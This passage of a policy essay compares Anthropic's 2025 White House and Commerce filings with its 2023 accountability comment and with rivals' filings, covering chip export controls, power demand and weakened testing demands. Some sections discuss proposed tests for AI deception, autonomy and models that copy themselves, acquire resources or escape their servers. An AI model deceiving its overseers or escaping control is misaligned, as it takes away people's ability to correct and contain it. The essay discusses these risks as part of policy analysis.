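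The way the categories divide the subject is a more serious problem for this question. Carvão and colleagues place Anthropic among both the safety advocates and the national security hawks. They instructed the model to look for a writer's underlying priorities and not to rely on key phrases alone, but the same instructions assign comments about export controls, technological dominance or a global AI race to the hawks. The instructions also list "adversary" and "emerging threats" among the hawks' typical phrases, and list "containment" for both groups.

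Suppose a company is worried that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen. Under the study's labels, it is a safety advocate if it writes about catastrophic risk and safeguards, but a hawk if it writes about the threat from adversaries and recommends export controls. A company that has stopped worrying about catastrophe and simply wants to beat China is also labeled a hawk. The labels therefore don't show whether Anthropic had restated its concern about risk in the language of security or replaced it with a different concern.

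The safety category is also loosely defined. Besides Anthropic, the only member it names in the industry is Intel, which recommended secure areas within processors, tools for tracing where data comes from, and a privacy-preserving way of training models. These are useful but have little to do with catastrophe. Without Intel, Anthropic looks even more isolated than the paper suggests.

In other places they make Anthropic sound tougher than it was. They describe it as advocating mandatory evaluations and binding regulation, although in the sentence they quote in support, Anthropic asks for required testing only "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. They also quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". In its letter, Anthropic warned only that such a theft could significantly harm the system. Their quotations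 from OpenAI and Google on state laws each contain an added word, though neither changes the meaning.

Finally, the study covers a single consultation, so it can show that Anthropic differed from other developers in March 2025, but not that the others had ever been more concerned about safety. Running the same instructions on the comments NTIA received in 2023 could test for a decline.

### A difference of kind or degree

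The best evidence against treating Anthropic as an exception is a filing by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic and all its main rivals fund to develop common safety practices. Its members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 14 March, the day after OpenAI and Google filed, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) told OSTP that it focused on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, and that the benefits of AI depended on managing risks to national security and public safety.

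The forum's recommendations overlap heavily with Anthropic's. It wanted the government to keep funding the science of measuring what AI models can do, with NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories in leading roles. It asked for test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, where much of America's nuclear weapons engineering is done, and for programmes in which government experts evaluate models before and after release. It also favoured closer work with Britain's AI Security Institute. It argued that the government should be involved because officials have knowledge and intelligence about CBRN weapons that companies lack.

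So OpenAI and Meta supported a submission about catastrophic misuse in the same week that they said little or nothing about such misuse under their own names. They may have thought it efficient to leave the subject to a specialist body. Still, officials were likely to judge a company's priorities by its own submission, and a filing on behalf of six companies can include only what all six will tolerate. Every evaluation the forum proposed was voluntary. Anthropic is also a member, and the forum's text does not show which companies pressed for what.

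Google's own filing is stronger counter-evidence, because Google alone was responsible for it. For the most capable systems, Google wanted the administration to identify abilities that could threaten national security and to work with industry on standard protocols and safeguards. It asked for federal research on mitigations such as tamper-proofing, and for international agreement on "risk thresholds". It also proposed that NIST write guidelines for "responsible scaling", an idea Anthropic had championed but left out of its letter.

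Anthropic and Google also differed little on disclosure. Google opposed broad legal requirements but suggested that governments urge companies to publish technical reports on their models. Anthropic called for disclosure but did not propose a legal duty either.

OpenAI offered less, but it did ask for common technical standards to protect frontier models from national security risks, and for classified intelligence to help companies deal with cyber and CBRN threats. Anthropic had made a similar request for intelligence sharing a week earlier. OpenAI's scheme might have persuaded more companies to submit to testing than an appeal to goodwill would have, because it offered them government contracts and legal protection. But it would also have meant losing state safety laws, with no federal obligation in their place.

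Voluntary testing did spread later. Microsoft's 2026 agreement with CAISI was to cover "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes", according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

On government testing for misuse, Anthropic differed from Google in degree. It gave the subject more space, supplied evidence and allowed for mandatory testing under certain conditions. Its difference from OpenAI was larger, but also one of degree. On law, the companies had different aims. OpenAI and Google asked the administration to remove obligations that states had imposed or might impose on frontier developers, and Anthropic did not. For anyone who thinks voluntary measures inadequate, this is probably the most important difference. But it comes more from what the others requested than from any new duty Anthropic proposed, since Anthropic's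 one sentence about required testing left the decision for later.

Anthropic was barely an exception on loss of control. OpenAI had raised the possibility of misaligned models in 2023 and did not return to it. Google mentioned progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), but only as a reason for federal action on leadership and security. The Frontier Model Forum kept to weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic proposed only a study of "control over" highly agentic models, in a passage mostly about theft.

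## The view that Anthropic restated catastrophic risk as national security

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote more about dangerous misuse than its rivals did, but described it in terms of national security. This may have been only a change of wording. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, and a company that feared engineered pandemics or uncontrollable AI had good reason to present its remedies as ways to stay ahead of China.

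Anton Leicht described this motive the same month in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. He suggested that safety advocates might be looking for a message that would appeal to the new administration. Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology, but they might be willing to make a strategic one safer. Leicht did not name Anthropic.

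Anthropic described AI risk in national security terms before Trump returned to office. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Amodei warned the Senate in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years, and that he argued a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. This makes it more plausible that the same worry lay behind the 2025 filings. But Anthropic was also asking for mandatory safeguards in 2023, so writing about national security did not require it to stop asking for them.

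A better test than vocabulary is therefore how each policy could reduce catastrophic risk, and how much of that reasoning Anthropic gave to officials. The reasoning for government testing is short. Officials who find a dangerous ability before a model's release have a chance to act on it. The reasoning for chips and electricity is longer, and Anthropic left some of the steps unstated.

### What Anthropic asked for on chips

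Most of the chip requests concerned the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic summarised the rule as placing few restrictions on advanced AI chip purchases by close allies (Tier 1), some limits on most other countries (Tier 2), and strict controls on adversarial nations (Tier 3). Anthropic's main worry was that Chinese companies would get chips through Tier 2 countries.

One route was an exemption for small orders. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s, the standard Nvidia chip for training AI, without a licence. An order of that size costs roughly $40 million, and it did not count against the country's cap. A smuggler could therefore place repeated orders just below the limit, and about thirty of them would supply 50,000 chips, as many as DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic asked the government to lower the limit but left the number to the four members of the committee that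 reviews buyers.

Anthropic also wanted agreements between governments. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. In April Anthropic added a safeguard against China using the chips remotely. As an incentive, it also suggested that Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and reliable controls could move up a tier or obtain more chips.

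Nvidia introduced the H20 chip in 2024 for sale to China, which the export rules then allowed. In its March letter, Anthropic also asked the administration to close what it called a loophole by restricting the H20. It conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for the first stage of training. But the H20 was very good at generating text, and developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many attempted answers and rewarding the good ones. The government had restricted the chip by late April, and Anthropic applauded the decision.

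Anthropic also asked for more funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security and for export restrictions on "certain model weights". Except for the restrictions on weights, these measures would bind chip sellers, foreign buyers and foreign governments. None would regulate how AI developers build or test models.

### The April comment

Anthropic's 29 April comment to the Commerce Department is mostly an argument about computing power. It begins with scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and training computation. Anthropic wrote that the computation used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. If more computation makes models more capable, a country without the best chips will fall behind.

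Anthropic expected the gap to widen. The power of AI chips doubles about every two years, but the rule would hold China at a fixed level, so by 2027 a country restricted to older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to open, so the estimate makes sense only if the permitted chips were already several years old.

As evidence that export controls were working, Anthropic cited the research group Epoch AI's finding that American laboratories had increased their training computation about fivefold each year since late 2021, and Chinese ones about threefold. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. It added that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

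Catastrophic misuse takes up one paragraph. Anthropic wrote that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in parts of biology. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon and had made fewer mistakes in critical tasks. It concluded that the United States must keep the technology from "ending up in the wrong hands".

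A footnote adds that Claude still made several critical errors when Anthropic looked at tasks from beginning to end, so the total help it could give was "still limited". The March letter had reported "concerning improvements" without that qualification, although it referred readers to the same technical document. The April account is fairer to the evidence, but it also makes the danger sound less immediate, which may be why Anthropic put the qualification in a footnote.

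In the comment, Anthropic does not discuss loss of control or state that the United States would use a longer lead to make AI safer. The benefits it lists are strategic advantage, domestic investment, the power to set standards, and technology developed "in alignment with American values and interests". "Alignment" here refers to a country's interests, though it is also the usual word for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

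### The missing step

Amodei had made a similar case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar": both the United States and China would have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have them. He wrote that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's medical and scientific benefits.

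That would be a very large-scale danger, and it is reasonable to count it as catastrophic misuse. But an American lead does not by itself stop a terrorist from making a pathogen or keep an American model under control. Like the April comment, the essay does not explain how the lead would help with either problem. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected to the choice itself, arguing that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only possibilities.

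Amodei explained the reasoning in an interview with ChinaTalk in February, a month before the White House filing. If the United States and China were level, he said, neither would have much reason to slow down, and anyone proposing safety legislation in the United States would be told that China would jump ahead. He called that argument "absolutely correct". He said export controls could create a lead, and that with a two-year lead the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He named both kinds of catastrophic risk, biological attacks by individuals and the "autonomous dangers" of the systems themselves, and admitted that the plan might be futile.

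This is the best evidence for the restatement view, because it shows that the head of Anthropic connected chip controls to safety at the time. He said that he had long believed in keeping the United States ahead and was only now talking about it. Set beside the two filings, the argument looks like this:

| Step | Where Anthropic made it |
|---|---|
| The most capable models need very large numbers of advanced chips | April comment, at length |
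| Export controls keep those chips from China and slow its developers | March letter and April comment |
| Adversaries then have weaker AI to use in attacks | March letter and April comment, briefly |
| A longer lead gives American developers time to make their models safe | Amodei's interview, but neither filing |
| American developers spend the time that way | Amodei noted in the interview that one law could bind them all; neither filing connects this to chips |

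The three steps in the filings address misuse by a hostile state. They would help less against terrorists, who can try to misuse an American model or download one that anybody can run. They help with terrorism mainly if Chinese developers are a likely source of capable models without safeguards. Anthropic's test of DeepSeek R1 could have supported that argument, but Anthropic left the test out of its April comment after describing it in March. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discussed both chips and safety tests when a member asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was. He started with the Nvidia chips used for R1, which DeepSeek had probably bought before the rules tightened in October 2023, and then turned to Anthropic's tests.

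Loss of control depends almost entirely on the last two steps. Officials could not have learned from the filings alone that Anthropic's chief executive wanted to use some of the lead to slow down.

The plan also needs a long lead. Amodei's example was two years, but in his essay he had judged that DeepSeek's model performed close to American models seven to ten months older. Six months of extra safety work would have used up most of that gap. CAISI's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 implied a gap of only about four months, though the test covered only hacking and did not measure the distance to the best American model.

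Officials might instead use the time a lead gives them to develop AI faster. Amodei suggested in the essay that a temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. In April Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Officials who believed this would have a strong reason to go faster.

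### Nvidia's reply and the question of motive

Nvidia criticised the Diffusion Rule when the Biden administration announced it in January, and rushed to praise Trump (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). After Anthropic published its comment, an Nvidia spokesperson attacked Anthropic directly, ridiculing the idea of people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in false pregnancy bumps or with live lobsters (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

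Anthropic did not invent these stories, but some of its examples are weak evidence about AI chips. Its source for the false pregnancy describes more than 200 Intel processors of a kind used in ordinary desktops. The lobster case did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Anthropic also described an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through South Korea. That is about $230 per chip, while Anthropic's own figures imply a price of about $23,500 for an H100. A more relevant case is in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

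More seriously, Nvidia accused Anthropic of wanting to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that national security was bigger than any single company's interest, and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

Anthropic stood to gain from the controls. It noted in the comment that a chip shortage was limiting American laboratories, so a cap on foreign purchases would leave more chips for companies like Anthropic. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic used Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so it had less reason than most to worry about offending Nvidia. But it does not seem to have been losing much business to China. Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that it had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Nvidia had a larger and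 more direct interest, since the rule would have reduced its sales, but neither company's motives are evidence of whether the controls would work.

Nvidia had a better argument on that question. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that the rule would force American chip makers to retreat from the rest of the world and that Huawei was already stepping in. Amodei had conceded part of this, telling ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years. But he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030, and thought policy should aim at those years. His answer depends on that forecast. If powerful AI takes longer, the controls will have given Huawei a protected market and provided less safety.

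Controls may also increase the appeal of open models, which bears directly on misuse because anyone can run and modify them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software developers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was greatest around the chip controls. Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to foreign technology makes open models more valuable to Chinese developers.

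They present this as an association, not a proven cause. China was encouraging open development years before the controls, and copying a project is very different from building a dangerous model. Still, if chip controls push Chinese developers towards open release, the controls could make misuse by terrorists easier while making military use by the Chinese state harder. Anthropic did not discuss this possibility in either filing.

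### What happened to the chip rules

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, within two weeks of Anthropic's filing on it. The decision went against Anthropic and made its proposals to lower the 1,700-chip threshold and let countries move between tiers moot.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would reverse the H20 ban and license sales to China again. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared exporting advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. TBPN Digest described the policy he was criticizing as allowing sales of chips only one generation behind the latest.

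Later in 2026, Jin and colleagues still wrote of "persistent restrictions on advanced AI hardware", so the administration had loosened the controls without abolishing them. Anthropic had also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights in 2025, and the next year the administration restricted models that included Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable.

### Whether the language of a race weakens safety rules

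Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this way of talking about AI is harmful in itself. He calls its result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. He writes that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

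His evidence against lasting leads is benchmark results from Stanford University. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures probably exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together once the leading models have nearly mastered a test. Amodei's reply was that the controls were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected them to matter when training needed millions.

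Abiri lists Anthropic with OpenAI and Google among the companies that used the AI race to ask for fewer rules. This is unfair to Anthropic. He quotes it as urging the government to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to make it easier for federal agencies to use AI, and did not ask for relief from safety rules.

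The broader objection is harder to dismiss because Amodei accepted part of it. He agreed that fear of China was a sound argument against American safety laws while the two countries were close in AI, and he wanted export controls to give the United States enough of a lead to adopt such laws. The filings asked for the controls but not the laws. The administration then kept talking about winning a race but relaxed the chip controls that were supposed to leave room for caution. An official who accepted Anthropic's account of the stakes but not its remedy would have had more reason than before to resist safety rules.

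Leicht argued that once AI becomes a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying they have not seen the secret capabilities, and can remove important choices from public accountability. These changes are difficult to reverse and could make AI less safe if a military race replaces a commercial one. He also thought that predictions of securitisation help bring it about, since other organisations adapt their proposals to what they expect the government to want. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so a weaker threshold that officials accept in the name of security may spread to other uses.

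Anthropic's requests carried some of this risk. It asked for classified channels, more security clearances for company staff and testing with the intelligence agencies. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is how to make a biological weapon, but the public then has to trust the officials and companies that see the results.

Later that spring, Leicht warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that obvious political opportunism can damage frontier AI policy's standing with both parties. Officials who suspect that a company is using talk of China to disguise a push for safety regulation may distrust both arguments.

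Anthropic later used the same language to support a rule for developers. In July 2025 it wrote that strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development were both crucial "for securing American AI leadership". The language of competition can therefore be used to argue for a safety rule, although Anthropic had not done so in March or April.

### Electricity

The power proposals are the hardest part of Anthropic's 2025 programme to see as a measure against catastrophe. In March, Anthropic predicted that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts by 2027, more than the largest nuclear power station in the United States produces. Because several companies would be training such models and many more customers would be using them, Anthropic proposed adding 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, with faster permits, faster approval of transmission lines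 and the use of federal land.

It did give one reason that bears on frontier risk. It warned that if developers could not get enough power at home, some might train their models or store the weights abroad, where authoritarian governments were offering cheap and abundant energy. Thieves or the host government might then obtain the weights. Developers might build systems "without proper security protocols", and a foreign power could disrupt the work or use it for coercion. The only step left unstated is that whoever takes the model uses it to cause a disaster.

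But in the same passage, Anthropic also said that a power shortage might lead developers to "postpone crucial R&D activities" until more power was available. A delay is not obviously bad for a company that wants time to make its systems safe, unless China keeps developing AI in the meantime. Anthropic listed the delay as a risk to American leadership and did not mention any benefit.

The chip policy would have made developers facing a power shortage more likely to delay than to relocate. In April Anthropic praised the Diffusion Rule for its caps on computing power abroad, which it expected to keep data centre construction in the United States. Fewer developers could have moved with those caps in force, so the argument about stolen weights would have been weaker than it became after the rule was rescinded.

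Anthropic nevertheless dropped that argument from its next and much longer document on the subject, *Build AI in America* (2025), published in July. The report estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, a year later than the March target. Anthropic expects a single training run to use a two-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028, and frontier training as a whole to need 20 to 25 gigawatts. The rest would mostly serve people using the finished models. According to the report, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States.

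The 33-page report does not discuss biological weapons, loss of control or the theft of model weights. It describes moving data centres abroad as a loss of jobs and leadership. The only specific security threat it mentions is that Chinese-made parts for the electricity grid may contain "backdoors", which would give an attacker hidden access. To address this, Anthropic proposed binding cybersecurity requirements for imported equipment.

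The report's most forceful legal proposal involves the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used in 2023 to impose reporting duties on AI developers. Anthropic suggested that the president could use it, as a last resort, to make electricity companies connect training centres to the grid sooner, because leadership in AI was vital to the "military advantages" of democratic countries. The report's subject partly explains the contrast, since a paper about power lines need not discuss pathogens, but Anthropic chose that subject and still discussed the military stakes.

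More electricity also means larger training runs, which hasten the arrival of the systems that Anthropic considered dangerous. Amodei had acknowledged this problem in February, when he told ChinaTalk that the two ways to stay ahead were to speed up or to hold the adversary back. He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but said that "the more of that you do, the less time you have to be careful". He preferred export controls because they widened the gap without reducing the time available for care.

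By that reasoning, chip controls create time for safety work and new power stations reduce it. A defender of Anthropic could answer that other companies will build the same models anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under American law than in an authoritarian state. That is a fair reason to care where the data centres go, but a weaker reason to want 50 gigawatts of them so quickly. It also depends on American law imposing requirements on the companies that use them.

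## The view that Anthropic's own filings narrowed

In 2025 Anthropic proposed very few legal duties for American AI developers, far fewer than it had in 2023. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, a 21-page response sent to NTIA in June 2023, proposed that developers of the largest models, including Anthropic, register their training runs, allow outside testing, disclose the results and hold back any model that was too dangerous. Most of these proposals are missing from Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House or appear there in a weaker form.

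### The June 2023 comment

Anthropic started from the problem that nobody could yet evaluate an advanced AI system thoroughly. It called the existing tests an "incomplete patchwork" and noted that seven doctoral students and a professor had needed six months to build BBQ, a narrow test for social bias. It warned that many people outside the laboratories thought the science was more mature than it was. It therefore asked first for research funding, and suggested NIST as a natural place for the work.

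Its legal proposals covered a model's life from training to release. Before starting a large training run, a developer would register it confidentially with its own government. Anthropic suggested 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run, as a plausible threshold for the time being. The registration could include:

- the model's size and type, and the total computing power
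- the expected completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring and halting the run
- the team members responsible

Anthropic considered computation a crude measure of a model's danger and wanted capability tests to replace it eventually. It also wanted auditors to examine models during training, immediately after training and before release. A finished model might need a new audit if a change by the developer, such as removing a filter, altered its abilities.

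Anthropic wanted the law to make external red teaming a condition of releasing an advanced model. NIST could run the tests centrally, or independent researchers could run them through remote access. Companies would also have to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public if that would expose trade secrets.

The most drastic proposal was to require every model to be evaluated against a risk threshold, which further research would define. A model below the threshold could be deployed after a compliance check. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were insufficient, the response would be to "halt deployment", notify regulators and decide on suitable safeguards before allowing release. Anthropic did not propose a level for the threshold or say which agency would have the power to stop a release.

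Anthropic named deception and autonomy as examples of "critical risks from advanced AI". It suggested testing whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn income, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. It had been doing some of this testing since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Anthropic described as trying to detect existential risks from AI. They were testing whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

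Testing for this is difficult because a model may have abilities it does not show in ordinary use. Models can often do new tasks after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Anthropic therefore argued that an auditor with only a customer's access will miss some of the model's abilities. But handing over the weights would risk a leak, so Anthropic was building an interface through which ARC could fine-tune the model without having the weights. Anthropic did not report any results from ARC's tests.

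Anthropic also asked for public funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. It hoped this research would eventually expose deception and unknown abilities before a model's release. It opposed any law requiring interpretable models because no developer could yet comply, but thought a requirement might become reasonable for models above a certain capability level.

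The comment also makes concessions to industry. Anthropic opposed making developers solely liable for every harm, wanted narrow disclosures, and asked for audits light enough not to undermine American competitiveness, a concern it already had before Trump's second term. The condition on audits could become a large loophole, because almost any demanding audit takes time that a foreign rival may not have to spend.

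### The two filings side by side

| Subject | June 2023 | March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing before release | Mandatory, once good testers are available | Required if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Weakened |
| Disclosure of evaluations | Required in the near term, confidentially if necessary | Government should encourage it | Weakened |
| Registry of large training runs | Compulsory and confidential, from about 10^26 FLOP | No request | Absent |
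| Halting deployment | Above a risk threshold, if safeguards are insufficient | No request | Absent |
| Government work on evaluations | More funding, with NIST as a natural home | NIST to develop tests, with classified computing and expert staff | Kept |
| Deception and autonomy | Standard tests for both | A study of security and control for highly agentic models | Weakened |
| Independent auditors | Skilled outsiders with deep access to models | Testing through a government institute under voluntary agreements | Weakened |
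| Interpretability | Public grants and incentives | No request | Absent |
| Laboratory security | Required software security standards | New NIST standards, with incentives through federal purchasing | Weakened |
| Tracking of AI chips | A possible registry to help check developers' compliance | Tighter export controls and action against smuggling | Changed in purpose |

The rows are not equally important, and the word "weakened" leaves out some gains. The 2025 laboratory security proposals put less legal pressure on companies but are much broader, including intelligence sharing and the physical protection of computing clusters. Anthropic also became stricter on model weights. In 2023 it suggested exploring ways to track exports of the most capable models' weights, and in 2025 it asked the government to restrict exports of some of those weights.

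Several smaller proposals also disappeared. In 2023 Anthropic had written that whistleblower protections "could prove crucial", suggested a framework for reporting safety incidents, and raised the possibility of penalising companies that failed to evaluate their systems and disclose the risks. It had also asked for guidance on how competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

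Lack of space does not explain the omissions. The White House accepted up to 15 pages and Anthropic sent ten.

### From requirements to encouragement

Anthropic qualified its 2023 demands. It wanted good external red teaming to exist before the law required it, and research to be done before a risk threshold was set. It also warned policymakers against fixing static standards too early. Several of its measures could not have worked in June 2023 because the tests and auditors did not exist yet. To that extent, its 2025 advice to build the government's testing capacity first is consistent with its earlier position.

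But two of Anthropic's 2023 demands could be met without better science. It wanted compulsory disclosure "in the near-term", and developers can report planned training runs to a registry without any new test. By March 2025, Anthropic was asking the government only to encourage disclosure, and it had dropped the registry proposal.

The condition for compulsory testing also changed. In 2023 Anthropic proposed making testing mandatory once the methods were good enough, whatever the tests might find, but in 2025 it proposed doing so if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks. The second condition is harder to meet because compulsory testing is one way to find that evidence. Voluntary tests can provide some, but only about the models of companies that volunteer.

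In his talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, put mandatory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on his wish list for the administration's plan. He praised Anthropic's submission, though for its ideas on monitoring the labour market.

### Misuse stayed and loss of control faded

Anthropic said more about misuse in 2025 than in 2023. The 2023 comment mentions weapons and cyberattacks but does not specifically mention biological weapons, which were central to Anthropic's case for testing in 2025.

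Coverage of loss of control, by contrast, shrank. In 2023 Anthropic discussed deception repeatedly and described research in which it used one language model to write questions that tested another for tendencies such as power-seeking. The March 2025 letter doesn't mention deception, and it treats autonomy as one of the defining abilities of "powerful AI" rather than as something to test for. Only the proposed study of highly agentic models still addressed loss of control.

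A programme built around misuse is designed to stop people who intend harm. It offers little protection against accidents, in which a well-meaning developer trains a system that behaves badly on its own. Preventing accidents may require changes in how companies build models, and by the time a finished model is given a weapons test, it is too late to make them. Some of the 2025 tests would still help indirectly, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would also be better at escaping from the one it runs on. But they would measure only whether it could escape, not whether it was inclined to deceive the people in charge of it.

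Officials know things about weapons that no AI company does, as the Frontier Model Forum pointed out. They have no such advantage in detecting deceptive models, which AI researchers probably understand better. This is a decent reason to ask the intelligence agencies to test for weapons first, but it doesn't justify leaving deceptive models out of the description of the risks, especially in a letter to government that predicts systems able to work alone for weeks.

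### Chip tracking and whom it was for

In 2023 Anthropic suggested that the government explore ways to verify that developers were complying with safety standards. A registry would track the transfer and use of cutting-edge AI chips, inspectors would audit compliance remotely or on site, and the government would take enforcement action against developers who broke the rules. The logic is that a developer can hide a training run more easily than the thousands of chips it needs, so officials who knew where the chips were could look for unregistered runs.

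Anthropic was tentative about all this, listing only "possible components" and raising concerns about privacy, cost and American competitiveness. But it would have been among the developers inspected.

By 2025 the purpose of monitoring chips was to keep them away from China. Export controls and the older idea both need good records of who owns advanced chips, so an export-control system could be a first step towards the older idea. But export records do not show what an American company is training in an American data centre, and Anthropic didn't ask for anything in 2025 that would show this.

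### How Anthropic described itself

Both filings contain a passage titled "About Anthropic", in which the company says it works on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems. The passages otherwise have little in common.

In a 2023 comment, Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company". It said its legal status as a public benefit corporation let it make choices that served its mission "even if they do not maximize shareholder value". That mission consisted of safety research, setting an example of responsible conduct, and engagement with policymakers. Anthropic said it built large models because safety researchers needed to study them. It also warned that, without public investment, a handful of private actors with mainly commercial motives would control the future of AI.

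In 2025 Anthropic was "a leading frontier AI model developer" and one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. It told the White House that by many benchmarks it had the most powerful AI system on the market, and that its customers ranged from Fortune 500 companies to government agencies. In that passage, it did not mention safety research or its legal status.

Some of the difference reflects Anthropic's growth. In June 2023 Claude had been on sale for about three months, and the company could not have claimed millions of users. Anthropic also kept its legal form. On its transparency page in July 2026, it still described itself as a public benefit corporation with a trust meant to insulate its mission from shareholder pressure. But it changed its case for why readers should listen, from its safety work in 2023 to its size and technical lead in 2025.

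### More evidence and fewer demands

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it told the government more about actual danger in 2025 than in 2023. The 2025 letter reports that a model already on sale had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, while the 2023 comment describes tests that might someday find dangers.

At about that time, Jack Clark also promised that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright about our views on AI", especially about how quickly powerful systems were arriving. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted this on his blog, with a link to a Politico interview with Clark. Willison wrote that he usually ignores such predictions from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he took Clark more seriously because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

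But because Anthropic was candid about the danger, the missing demands are harder to explain. In 2023 it asked for compulsory measures because of risks it could only anticipate. If its demands had depended on the evidence, it should have asked for more in 2025, or at least as much.

A better defence is that the government had already done some of what Anthropic wanted. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute after Biden's 2023 order, and in August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This met much of the 2023 request for government work on evaluations and some of the request for outside testing. By 2025 it made sense to ask the administration to preserve the institute, which it might well have abolished.

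The institute could not compel anyone, however, and its voluntary agreements were no substitute for a law making external red teaming a condition of release. The agreements also did not address the demands on registration or halting deployment.

This defence fails for the registry. Four months after Anthropic suggested 10^26 operations as the threshold, Biden's order used the same number for its reporting duties. It is unclear whether Anthropic's comment influenced the choice, but the order included much of what Anthropic had asked for. It also went further than the registry Anthropic had proposed by covering the owners of very large computing clusters.

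Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. When Anthropic wrote to the White House 45 days later, it did not ask for the duty to be restored or mention that it had ended. The omission in March 2025 therefore could not mean that the duty was already in place, as an omission in December 2024 might have.

Asking the White House to restore the reporting duty would have been awkward, since the request for ideas cited Biden's order as an example of harmful policy. But Anthropic defended other work from the Biden years. It asked Trump to keep the AI Safety Institute, praised parts of the Diffusion Rule and recommended using Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It could have asked for a narrower reporting duty on security grounds, perhaps limited to the theft of weights and the results of weapons-related tests. That would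 have fit the rest of the letter and given the government the information Anthropic said the government lacked.

### Whether the narrowing began in 2024

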